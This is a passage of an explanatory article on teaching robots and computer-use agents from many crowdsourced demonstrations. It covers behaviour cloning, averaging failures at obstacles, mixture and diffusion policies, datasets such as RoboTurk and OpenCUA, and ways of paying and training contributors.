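# Crowdsourcing behaviours for autonomous agents: learning policies from many human or machine contributors

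## What it means to learn behaviour from a crowd

Crowdsourcing behaviours for autonomous agents means teaching a machine to act using contributions from many people or other machines. Some contributors demonstrate a task, for instance by steering a robot arm from a distance (teleoperation) while software records the motions. Others provide a finished rule for acting, such as a controller that someone trained earlier. The agent, which may be a physical robot or a program in a simulated world, has to turn these contributions into its own behaviour.

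The main reason to learn from a crowd is that recordings of robots at work are slow and expensive to make, and a crowd can share the work. In *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) name this expense, together with the limits of simulation, as the main reason robot learning has not improved with scale as reliably as language and vision models have. But the members of a crowd differ from one another, while the standard learning method assumes that there is a single teacher and, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), that this teacher acts optimally.

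### The basic terms

The running example is a small cart driving towards a post. The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, which here consists of the cart's position and heading and the post's position. An *action* is what the agent does next, which here is a steering value between −1 (hard left) and +1 (hard right).

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. For example, when the post is dead ahead, a policy might steer left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Some authors instead define a policy by the probability of each next state, such as a probability of 0.8 that the cart is to the left of the post a moment later.

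A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions in which a contributor attempts a task, such as one person's drive past the post. *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes that a demonstration can also consist of states alone. This matters when the contributor and agent have different bodies, because a robot often cannot execute a human's actions directly (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

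*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of a policy that predicts the demonstrated action from the state. *Physical AI* (2026) and *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) give the same objective for it, up to notation:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of demonstrated state-action pairs and $\pi_\theta$ is a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training raises the probability the policy assigns to the contributors' actions. Suppose that in one state eight demonstrations go left and two go right. If $p$ is the probability of left, the objective for that state is $8\log p + 2\log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.8$.

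*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are equal:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If the contributors split 50/50 between left and right and the learned policy splits 60/40, the divergence is about 0.02. The order of the two distributions matters. If the policy instead never turns right, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, because the policy rules out something that half of the contributors did, while $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

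Let $p$ be the frequencies of actions in the data and $q$ the learned policy. Behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, because this equals a constant minus the expected log-likelihood, which cloning maximises. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the clone therefore ends up close to the pooled habits of the whole crowd. The objective weights contributors by how many recordings they supply, regardless of skill, so one with a thousand recordings counts ten times as much as one with a hundred.

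*Compounding error* is the process in which small mistakes carry the agent into states absent from the demonstrations, where it makes larger ones. The cart steers a little wide, reaches a verge where no contributor drove, and has no example of how to get back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic result that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in expectation over $T$ steps.

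*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. Suppose the agent never recovers from its first mistake. That mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 4.9, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. Doubling the run to 200 steps roughly quadruples the expected number, to about 19.

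How severe this problem is depends on whether actions are continuous or discrete. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for any smooth, deterministic learned policy, even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own. With discrete actions, the error grows at most polynomially, and training on log-likelihood can sometimes remove this growth. They also proved that plain cloning avoids the problem when the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. Their result concerns one expert, but it gives some reason to hope that a varied crowd could make cloning safer, because its members stray into more states than one careful driver would.

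Ross and colleagues proposed a different solution, called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data gathered so far. The expert must stay available, which is harder to arrange with paid crowd workers who have already logged off.

### How contributors differ

Contributors can differ in skill, method, aims and intent. Distinguishing these differences is useful because a fix for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

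Differences in skill are the most familiar kind. Suppose five drivers all mean to pass the post on the left with a steering value of −0.7, but their hands wobble and the recorded values are −0.5, −0.6, −0.7, −0.8 and −0.9. The average is −0.7. Pooling works well for this kind of difference because random slips cancel. It fails for a beginner who always turns too late, because a constant bias does not cancel. The natural remedy in that case is to estimate each contributor's skill and give the weaker ones less weight.

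Two equally skilled contributors can also disagree, because many tasks have several sound solutions. *Physical AI* gives the example of a cup that one person lifts by the handle and another by the rim; a grasp halfway between may miss both. Estimating each person's skill doesn't help here, because both are right. The policy must be able to represent both solutions and then follow one of them through.

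Contributors also differ in their aims. One driver wants to arrive as soon as possible, while another wants to keep a tray of glasses from sliding. Each may succeed perfectly, but a demonstration of the wrong task is no use to the agent. The agent therefore needs to know what each contribution was for, or judge it against its own task. Gammelli and colleagues allow for aims to be recorded by defining a dataset in which each demonstration is paired with a context, such as a description of the task. A policy can then take this context as input.

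Bad intent ranges from carelessness to sabotage. A careless worker clicks through the task to collect the payment, so the chosen actions bear little relation to the state. A saboteur supplies demonstrations that look competent but do harm. Averaging offers little protection against either, because it relies on contributors making independent errors, and one person with three accounts counts as three contributors. The remedies, which resemble security measures more than statistical ones, are to check work before paying for it, limit how much any one source can affect the result, and exclude some sources.

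The recordings seldom show why contributors behaved differently. Suppose seven of ten accounts steer left around a post and three steer right. The three may belong to people who prefer the right-hand side, in which case both routes should be kept. But the data would look the same if they belonged to beginners who misjudged the gap, whose recordings should be given less weight; to inspectors who wanted to see the far side of the post, whose recordings should be set aside as examples of another task; or to a single spammer, whose recordings should be deleted.

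### Left or right at an obstacle

The trouble with averaging over methods is easy to work out in full. Let the post stand dead ahead, let a share $p$ of the contributors steer left (−1) and let the rest steer right (+1). All of them get past. A model that trains on squared error looks for the single steering value $a$ that minimises

$$L(a) = p\,(a+1)^2 + (1-p)\,(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 2(2p-1)\,a + 1$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 1 - 2p$, which is just the average of the demonstrated actions.

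With a 50/50 split, the loss is lowest at $a = 0$, which is straight ahead into the post. The loss there is 1, compared with 2 for either safe action, so the crash is the better prediction by the measure used in training. More data does not help, because the model is already at the exact minimum.

With a 60/40 split, the average moves to $a = -0.2$, so the cart steers slightly towards the majority's side and still hits the post. This steering value has a loss of 0.96, compared with 1.6 for a full left turn and 2.4 for a full right turn. If the cart needs a steering value of at least 0.5 in either direction to clear the post, the average is safe only if at least three quarters of the contributors choose the same side.

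Other training objectives behave differently:

| Objective | 50/50 split | 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 (crash) | −0.2 (crash) |
| Absolute error | any value from −1 to +1 is equally good | −1 (passes left) |
| Log-likelihood, two separate options | left 0.5, right 0.5 | left 0.6, right 0.4 |
| Log-likelihood, one bell curve | centre at 0 | centre at −0.2 |

Minimising absolute error gives the median instead of the mean, which settles the 60/40 case but leaves the 50/50 case undecided. It is less reliable when an action has many parts. *Physical AI* warns that it takes the median of each part separately and may combine pieces of different manoeuvres into one that does not work. The bottom row shows that the log-likelihood objective does not by itself prevent the crash. If the policy can express only a single bell curve (a Gaussian), the best-fitting curve is centred on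 the average, so the most likely action is again the crash.

A policy that can represent left and right as separate options avoids averaging them, but it has to stay with its choice. If passing the post takes five steps and the policy chooses again at each step, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it picks the same side at all five steps only about 9% of the time.

Experiments support the first part of this. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a real robot arm had to push a block to a target with an obstacle in the way. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left around the obstacle and half went right. A policy cloned with squared error failed all 20 trials and tended to push the block forward into the obstacle. A controller that picked actions by how close they would bring the scene to the goal succeeded in 95% of trials, and a method that learned the value of each action from rewards succeeded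 in 90%.

Averaging is only part of the difficulty. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several policies to steer a simulated walking robot among obstacles. The policy trained by plain cloning collided in 56% of trials on familiar kinds of map and 80% on new ones. Two policies built to represent several possible actions did no better overall, with collisions in 55% to 81% of trials. Peng and colleagues think these policies switched between routes on the way, but acknowledge that they have not shown this for each collision. Their own policy computes the open passages from the layout of the obstacles, selects one, and takes that selection into account at the next step. It succeeded in 96.5% of trials on familiar kinds of map and 95.2% on new ones. All the demonstrations came from one path planner,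 so even a single contributor can produce demonstrations that differ in method, and a crowd is far more likely to do so.

### Early work with an online crowd

In 2014 Chung, Forbes and colleagues, in *Accelerating Imitation Learning through Crowdsourcing*, had a robot arm at the University of Washington build designs from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Other groups had already paid online workers to outline objects for a robot to grasp, or had people steer a robot through a maze over the web. In this project the crowd supplied goals, and the robot used its own routine to pick up and place blocks. Workers clicked coloured blocks onto a 9 × 9 grid to make a picture of a car, person, house, flower, fish, snake, turtle or chick, 100 designs for each, and other workers rated the results from 1 to 5. Chung and colleagues' slides on the project give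 a total of more than 1,000 workers. To choose what to build, the robot searched all the designs for the wanted object and picked the one with the lowest score on each of three measures. The first measured only how hard the design was to build, based on the number of blocks and their closeness to the edge of the workspace. The second weighted difficulty and the crowd's ratings equally. The third put a quarter of the weight on difficulty and three quarters on how far the design differed from the user's own. In the full demonstration the user then chose among the three winners.

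Some of the crowd's designs were easier to build than those of three local participants. In one run the robot failed to build its user's tree but succeeded with a crowd design that the user picked instead. The easiest designs were also the least liked and the least similar to the user's own, and adding the ratings to the score produced figures that were better liked but harder to build. When 11 students compared the three scores, they rated difficulty alone lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the study provides little evidence of what people prefer. Chung and colleagues had collected the designs without quality control, and some spammers sent repeated designs from several accounts while others ignored the instructions. Later the same year the group used crowdsourcing for actions instead of pictures. In *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Crowdsourced Action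 Fixes*, Forbes, Chung and colleagues (2014) had one user demonstrate an action, let the robot search for situations in which the action would fail, and asked 31 crowd workers to repair it for those situations.

### Four views of what to do with a crowd

Researchers have since taken four main approaches to using an agent's contributors. The first is to pool everyone's demonstrations and train a single model on them, which large teleoperation platforms such as RoboTurk made practical. The second is to recruit, train and guide contributors so that they supply what the agent lacks. The third is to estimate each contributor's skill from the data and give more weight to the more skilled contributors. The fourth is to have the agent select or mix contributors' policies to suit its own task, as in Giovanni Russo's control formulation.

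## Pooling everyone's demonstrations in one model

Pooling everyone's demonstrations into one dataset is simple because nobody has to rate the contributors or work out why they differ. It also averages out random slips and covers more states than one expert would reach. With enough data, even situations too rare for any one person to record appear often enough to learn from. A supporter of pooling would therefore pay for more recordings before paying anyone to judge the contributors.

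The best support for this view comes from very large datasets. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) describes a robot model trained on more than 100,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, shops, factories and offices. The people used handheld grippers, so recording required no robot. In a test with up to 20,000 hours of this data, the model's error in predicting unseen actions fell as data was added, and adding data helped more than enlarging the network. After further training on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data, and on less than 10 hours per task on average, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for an earlier robot model, π0.5. The two models differ in more than their data, so the gap does not measure the effect of pooling alone. The team also selected the 10,000 hours for quality and cut stretches in which nothing happened.

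### RoboTurk

*RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first large tests of crowdsourced teleoperation. Its platform lets remote workers control a simulated robot arm with an iPhone. The phone's camera and motion sensors track its position, and the robot's gripper follows the phone's movements. The worker watches live video in a web browser and feels a vibration when the arm touches something. A coordination server starts a separate cloud simulation for each worker, so many people can work at once without powerful computers.

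In a study with eight students, sorting objects into bins took 90 seconds on average with the phone, 79 with a virtual reality controller, 113 with a 3D mouse and 151 with a keyboard. The difference between the phone and the virtual reality controller was not statistically significant. The platform worked between California and a data centre in China, though tasks took 24 to 28 seconds longer than with a data centre in Oregon.

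Remote contractors then recorded 137.5 hours of data in 22 hours of platform time, so an average of about six were steering arms at once. Even this early dataset pooled only some of their 3,224 attempts, keeping the 2,218 that succeeded and leaving out the 31% that failed. The successes were 1,071 at sorting objects into bins and 1,147 at fitting nuts onto pegs, according to RoboTurk's project page, *Robotic Skill Learning with Large Human Datasets*.

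To test whether more demonstrations help, Mandlekar and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. The agent received a reward only for completing the task. In 90% of practice runs it started from a random state in a demonstration, so it often began close to success. The table gives the average score out of 1,000 over ten training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

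| Demonstrations | Placing a can in its bin | Fitting a round nut on its peg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| 1 | 278 ± 351 | 381 ± 467 |
| 10 | 273 ± 417 | 663 ± 435 |
| 100 | 385 ± 466 | 575 ± 470 |
| 1,000 | 641 ± 421 | 775 ± 388 |

The largest dataset gave the best average on both tasks, but the trend is noisy. Some training runs never learned the task and scored zero, which is why the standard deviations are so large. On the can task, the gap between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations is 256 points with a standard error of about 200, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment is also weak evidence about cloning a crowd's behaviour, because the agent used the contributors' recordings only as places to start practising and did not copy their actions.

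A year later, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, extended the platform to three real robot arms and did try cloning. In one week, 54 people recorded 2,144 demonstrations totalling 111 hours. They searched a cluttered bin for certain objects, stacked cups and bowls into towers, and laid towels and clothes flat on a table. After a five-minute tutorial and a supervised hour, each person could continue unsupervised. Their speed varied widely, but they got faster with practice, mainly by learning to turn the phone more skilfully.

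Cloning the laundry task from the whole dataset failed, and Mandlekar and colleagues attributed this to the diversity of the demonstrations. Two people who started with a similarly crumpled towel might flatten it in completely different ways. Cloning had some success when they kept only the segments in which the arm moves to a corner of the towel and lifts it. These segments are more alike, but they are also a shorter and easier task, so the comparison does not show how much of the failure came from diversity.

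### How a model keeps several methods apart

Much later work has tried to handle this diversity in demonstrations by changing the model. If some contributors pass a post on the left and others on the right, a policy trained with squared error would average the two routes and hit the post. Mixture outputs and diffusion policies can keep the routes separate, and action chunking helps the agent stay on the route it has chosen. Robot policies often combine these techniques.

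With a *mixture output*, the network predicts several bell curves instead of one, together with a weight for each:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(a;\ \mu_k(s),\ \sigma_k(s)^2\right)$$

Here $w_k$ is the probability of using curve $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its centre and width. To act, the agent picks a curve according to the weights and draws an action from it. Suppose that 60% of contributors steer −1 and 40% steer +1. The best single curve is centred on −0.2, and its average log-likelihood is about −1.40. Two curves of width 0.1, centred on −1 and +1 with weights 0.6 and 0.4, raise this to about 0.71. Because training maximises the log-likelihood, it now favours the two safe routes over the crash between them.

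*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* includes a related technique as an extra training signal. The network outputs several candidate actions, and training adjusts only the one closest to what the contributor did. One candidate can then specialise in going left and another in going right, because demonstrations of one route no longer alter the candidate for the other.

*Action chunking* means predicting a short sequence of actions at once. If passing the post takes five steps and the agent predicts five actions per chunk, it can stay on one side every time. If passing takes ten steps, the agent chooses twice, and if it favours the same side 60 to 40 each time, its two choices match in 52% of runs. Longer chunks make switching sides rarer, but the agent cannot react to anything new until the chunk ends. Chunking alone does not prevent averaging, since a model trained on squared error predicts the average chunk.

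*Diffusion policies* and the closely related *flow-matching* policies start from random noise and turn it into an action in several small steps. In flow matching, training takes a recorded action $a$, draws noise $\epsilon$ from a standard bell curve and blends the two:

$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded action. The network receives the blend, $\tau$ and the agent's observation, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, $a - \epsilon$. To act, the agent draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions until $\tau$ reaches 1. Xiaomi's model does this in five steps.

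The post shows how this can avoid a crash. Let half the contributors steer −1 and half +1. Given a blend $x$, the best guess at the recorded action is

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau x}{(1-\tau)^2}\right)$$

For $x = 0.3$, the guess is 0.04 at $\tau = 0.1$, 0.54 at $\tau = 0.5$ and almost exactly 1 at $\tau = 0.8$. The early guess is close to the average, which would cause a crash, but the agent does not act on it. The starting noise determines which side the guess settles on as the noise clears.

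It is less clear how much this ability matters in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow-matching policies with squared-error policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The squared-error policies did about as well on most benchmarks and fell behind mainly on tasks that need high precision. Pan and colleagues also tested averaging 64 of the flow policy's random choices instead of using one. On Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, success fell only from 97% to 95%. If the policy had learned two clearly separate routes, averaging them should have lowered success much more.

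Pan and colleagues think the benchmarks contain too few demonstrations to include two people taking conflicting actions in nearly the same state. Architecture and chunk length mattered more than the ability to represent several methods, so an unsuitable network is another possible reason for the 2019 laundry failure. But in their illustration with conflicting data, the squared-error policy still chooses an action between the demonstrated ones, and such conflicts should become more common when a large crowd records the same situations many times.

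### Bad methods stay in the model

None of these techniques distinguishes good methods from bad ones, because the training objective does not measure whether the recorded actions worked. If 5% of demonstrations contain a bad choice at a certain kind of step, a perfectly trained policy makes that choice 5% of the time. Over ten such steps, if the choices are independent, about 40% of runs contain at least one bad choice. More data from the same crowd does not lower these rates, because it only makes the estimate of 5% more precise.

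Trained policies do not reliably reproduce these proportions either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies on a version of Push-T in which turning the block clockwise works as well as turning it anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so each training batch was exactly balanced. Each policy still favoured one direction, taking it in 97.6% of rollouts on average. The favoured direction varied between training runs.

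When Zhang and colleagues computed the denoising steps directly from the demonstrations, without a trained network, both directions appeared about equally often. The problem therefore comes from what the network learns, not from diffusion itself. They trace it partly to the random pairing of actions with noise during training, which makes the network more likely to predict averages where the two methods overlap. They instead paired each action with nearby noise from the same batch, which raised the share of the less common method by a factor of 6 to 14.6 on three simulated tasks.

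If a model trained on a crowd's demonstrations collapses onto one method, it could lose a bad minority habit or a good one. In the balanced data, which direction survived was random. The remedy does not solve this problem because it uses no information about success, so it would presumably preserve bad methods as well as good ones.

Weaker contributors can cause other problems too. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used policies with mixture outputs. They found that, on one simulated task, an equal mix of better and worse operators needed 13% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate values predicted. They also found that slow operators produced slow policies.

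### A fleet of identical robots

By 2026 teams were collecting hundreds of times more data than the first RoboTurk dataset contained, and controlling the collection more tightly. In *AIRoA MoMa*, Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues (2026) recorded 80,809 hours of teleoperation with 56 Toyota robots of the same model at eight sites. Each robot has one arm on a wheeled base. The operator moves a device whose joints match the robot's, so the robot mirrors the operator's posture. Operators complete training before recording and follow templates that divide each task into steps, such as moving to a shelf and then grasping a bottle. Each recording includes a label for whether each step succeeded.

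Using identical robots removes most physical differences, and the templates remove many differences in aim and method. But Takanami and colleagues report that the individual robots and sites still vary in hardware, operators and environment.

They first narrowed the recorded data to 75 tasks, about 38,000 hours, then discarded recordings with delays, sudden jumps, unusual durations or corrupted video. This left 15,952 hours for training, about a fifth of the original pool. They weighted the 75 tasks equally during training so that the most frequently recorded ones would not dominate. They also released 5,025 hours to the public, made up of 1.18 million successful steps that passed stricter checks.

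π0.5 was trained further on the fleet's 15,952 hours of data and then fine-tuned on five tasks. The resulting policies succeeded in 60 of 70 trials (86%). Each trial tested a single step from a set starting position, so these figures are not success rates for whole tasks. When π0.5 was fine-tuned on the same five tasks without the fleet's data, it succeeded in 35 of 42 trials (83%). This small gap could easily be due to chance, and the comparison was not controlled, because the version without the fleet's data had four times as many fine-tuning updates. The results are therefore little evidence that the pooled data improved success on these tasks, although the fleet-trained version may have reached a similar level with less fine-tuning.

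Other large collections are open to researchers. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) released 3,500 hours of teleoperation covering 195 tasks in more than 130,000 recordings. Policies trained on this data can fold boxes and pull credit cards out of wallets.

### Recording people at their computers

Crowds can also demonstrate tasks for software agents, which operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. These demonstrations are easier to crowdsource than robot control because contributors already own the equipment. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that runs in the background on a contributor's computer and records the screen, mouse and keyboard. Their dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. Annotation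 took six months and cost about $20,000.

A raw recording can contain thousands of mouse and keyboard events, which software compresses into actions such as "click here" or "type this text". The software then pairs each action with a picture of the screen. For a click, it uses a picture from before the mouse began to move, because just before the click the cursor is often already on the button, which would reveal where to click.

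The contributors came from several sources. These figures count recordings before the final check:

| Source | People | Recordings | Recordings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students inside the project | 38 | 4,943 | 130 |
| Students from other universities | 135 | 5,168 | 38 |
| Prolific, an online marketplace for paid participants | 294 | 1,218 | 4 |
| Four annotation companies | 167 | 12,766 | 76 |

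Prolific supplied 46% of the people but only 5% of the recordings, so a model cloned from these recordings mostly copies the habits of students and company annotators.

A model trained directly on about 27,000 pooled recordings completed only 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks. Wang and colleagues had a language model compare the screen before and after each step. Training skipped the steps it labelled wrong or redundant. For each correct step, the language model wrote reasoning that could lead to it, including comments on earlier mistakes. In one test, success rose from 11.5% with a simpler kind of reasoning to 15.3% with this more detailed kind. Recordings with mistakes were still useful because they gave the agent examples of noticing and correcting an error.

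With the improved method, adding data raised success on OSWorld from 9.8% to 18.5%, even though most of the added recordings came from operating systems other than the benchmark's. The dataset grew from 7,000 Ubuntu recordings to 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS. The largest model reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with 5.0% for the general model it started from. This was the best result for an open model at the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4%. Human demonstrations account for only part of the gain, since the training data also included 8,000 runs by another AI system and a large amount of general text and images.

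The trained agents still mixed good and bad methods. When asked to reopen a closed browser tab, one agent sometimes used a one-step keyboard shortcut and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many steps. Wang and colleagues note that agents may fail when they choose the harder method. They also warn that contributors do not always know the most efficient way to do a task, and copying them does not train a model to favour the shortcut.

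Newer projects record people in more detail or use existing videos. For *CUA-Suite* (2026), Nayak, Lin and colleagues asked people to design and perform about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications, such as 3D modelling and accounting programs. They recorded 55 hours of continuous video along with the path of the cursor, which still screenshots leave out. In their preliminary tests, existing models failed about 60% of tasks in such applications. *Video2GUI* (2026) describes a way to avoid recruiting contributors by filtering YouTube videos of people using software and labelling the actions automatically. This method can draw on far more people, but nobody has trained or tested them.

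## Recruiting, training and guiding the contributors

The operators of the Toyota fleet trained before recording and followed fixed templates. Some researchers think this kind of preparation matters more than the number of contributors. One argument is that when a project throws away half of its recordings, each one it keeps takes twice as much of people's time. Another is that contributors who never learn what was wrong with a recording will probably make the next one the same way.

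A poor demonstration is also hard to recognise afterwards, because a contributor can complete the task and still teach the robot badly. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) programmed a simulated arm to demonstrate grasping an object and inserting a peg, and every demonstration succeeded. Policies trained on 30 demonstrations with similar paths, grip angles and timing succeeded in 87.5% of grasping attempts and 62.5% of insertion attempts. When one of these features varied between demonstrations, success fell to between 0% and 12.5%. Checking whether each demonstration succeeded would not have caught the problem, though larger datasets might tolerate more variation.

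### Pay and other incentives

Many contributors work for money. A San Francisco startup offered people $20 an hour to walk robot dogs through the city, with no robotics experience required (Compton, 2026, *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*). Developers are also paying people across India to film themselves doing housework (Hadid, 2026, *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*).

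Wages can exceed the cost of computing. Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built a teleoperation platform, described in *COBALT*, that lets several people steer simulated robots using one graphics processor. They estimate that sharing the processor among four people cuts the computing cost of 1,000 demonstrations from $7.67 to $1.92, if each person records 120 an hour. At that pace, recording them takes a little over eight hours of work in total, which would cost about $167 in wages at $20 an hour.

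The work can also be dull. Fernando Flores, a robot operator, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). Some researchers have therefore looked for reasons other than pay for people to contribute.

For *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let visitors keep the sweets they picked up with it. In all, 231 people took part in 817 sessions. When two kinds of sweet were about equally easy to pick up, visitors spent twice as long on the more popular kind. When the same sweet was offered in both an open bin and a closed plastic bag, they spent 4.18 times as long on the bag. This suggests that people enjoy a challenge, although the bag also takes longer to open. Visitors who looked at the leaderboard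 recorded more and better demonstrations, but keener people may have been more likely to look.

Attracting visitors did not guarantee useful data. They spent 36% of their time playing freely instead of doing the set tasks. On four of the six tasks, a policy trained on both their task recordings and expert recordings did worse than one trained on expert recordings alone. On a task with a jelly bean dispenser, the average score fell from 49 to 9 out of 100. Policies trained first on the mixture and then on just the expert recordings did better than those trained only on expert recordings on four of the six tasks.

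*RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025) turns teleoperation into a game. Players control a real robot arm over the web by moving a small 3D-printed controller. The screen shows a time limit, and players earn points and badges. Each game is a playful version of a useful task. For example, to help a robot learn to scan the barcode on a bottle, players check out toy groceries, and each successful scan sets off a beep and virtual confetti.

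In a study with 18 novices, each person used both the game and a plain interface. They rated the game 27% more intuitive, 24% more enjoyable and 24% more motivating, and completed 77.1% of tasks with it, compared with 69.7% with the plain interface. The difference in ratings was statistically significant for two of the three games. Some of that difference may come from the game's 3D display, which had a moving camera that gave a sense of depth, while the plain interface showed ordinary camera views. The sessions lasted an hour at most, so they do not show whether people would keep playing for weeks without pay.

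The researchers then trained policies on 200 game demonstrations together with 80 or 150 demonstrations of the real task. Compared with training on the real task alone, this raised the success rate by 16 percentage points at arranging a desk, 56 at scanning the bottle and 16 at packing a box. With 25 trials per policy, the bottle gain is far too large to be chance, but the desk gain, from three successes to seven, could easily be.

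When they repeated the test with π0.5, which had already been trained on other robot data, the game data helped mainly with unfamiliar starting positions. Success rates from those positions rose by 48 points for the bottle and 36 for the box. From familiar positions, the rate rose by 12 points for the bottle and did not change for the box.

These gains show that demonstrations of a related task can help. Mirchandani and colleagues did not record the same toy tasks without the game, so it is unclear whether the game improved the data. They also do not say who played the game to produce the 200 demonstrations, so the training results are not evidence that volunteers can supply such data.

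### Training people before they record

Agarwal and colleagues give contributors a short course before they start. In the calibration exercises, contributors move the robot's gripper to a target, turn a beam to match a target, and then match position and angle together. The evaluation exercises add time limits and measure errors. In one, contributors trace lines that get steadily thinner.

In a test of this course with twelve people, six chosen at random completed it first. Everyone then recorded five successful attempts at each of four simulated tasks with each of two devices from a set of four (a phone, a virtual reality headset, a 3D mouse and a keyboard). The trained group finished tasks faster (t = −4.26, p < 0.0001) and restarted them less often (test statistic −4.88, p = 0.000001). The researchers give the size of these effects only in charts.

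The p-values probably overstate the evidence. If the test had used one average per person, a t-statistic of −4.26 would give a p-value of about 0.0008. The test therefore seems to have treated repeated recordings by the same person as independent, so one unusually slow person could have strongly affected the result. The study also did not compare policies trained on each group's recordings, and a faster recording is not necessarily more useful.

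Sun and colleagues compared policies in a study with 20 novices and a real robot arm. Participants wore an augmented reality headset and handled real objects while lining up their fingertips with a virtual gripper. Ten of them practised with visual cues: a tube that marked the path, colours that showed whether the grip angle was right, and a speed bar. The other ten practised without cues. Each participant in both groups practised 90 times. Everyone then recorded new demonstrations without cues, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's 30 demonstrations of a task.

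| Average success of the robot | Practice with cues | Practice without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl, after practice | 55% | 0% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 85% | 46% |

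The cues covered only the prism, so the participants had learned something they could apply to other objects. Practice alone made almost no difference. RoboTurk's contributors got faster with practice, but these results suggest that people can gain experience at a task without getting better at teaching it.

Another ten novices received live warnings about speed, collisions and reach while they recorded. Their policies succeeded in 20% of attempts with the prism, 27% with the cube and none with the two objects. The live warnings covered different things from the training cues, so these results do not show whether training is better than live feedback.

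The study used one robot and one learning method, and experts had to choose the right path, grip and speed for that setup. Ninety practice runs are also a lot of effort when each task needs only 30 recordings. This kind of training therefore seems better suited to paid operators who stay for weeks than to people who try a robot once in a café.

### A dataset from more than 50 novices

After their user study, Agarwal and colleagues recruited a larger crowd of more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries, who used phones to record 6,746 demonstrations of six simulated tasks in five days. Including the recordings from the user study, the dataset contains 7,510 demonstrations and 50.6 hours of data.

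The platform automatically measures the quality of each recording. One measure is path length, the total distance the gripper travels:

$$D = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$. If the gripper moves 30 cm straight to a cube, the path length is 30 cm. If it overshoots by 10 cm and comes back, the path length is 50 cm.

Another measure is jitter, which captures sudden changes in speed. The software finds the largest acceleration $a_t$ in each of $N$ short, overlapping stretches of the recording and averages them:

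$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w=1}^{N} \max_{t \in w} a_t$$

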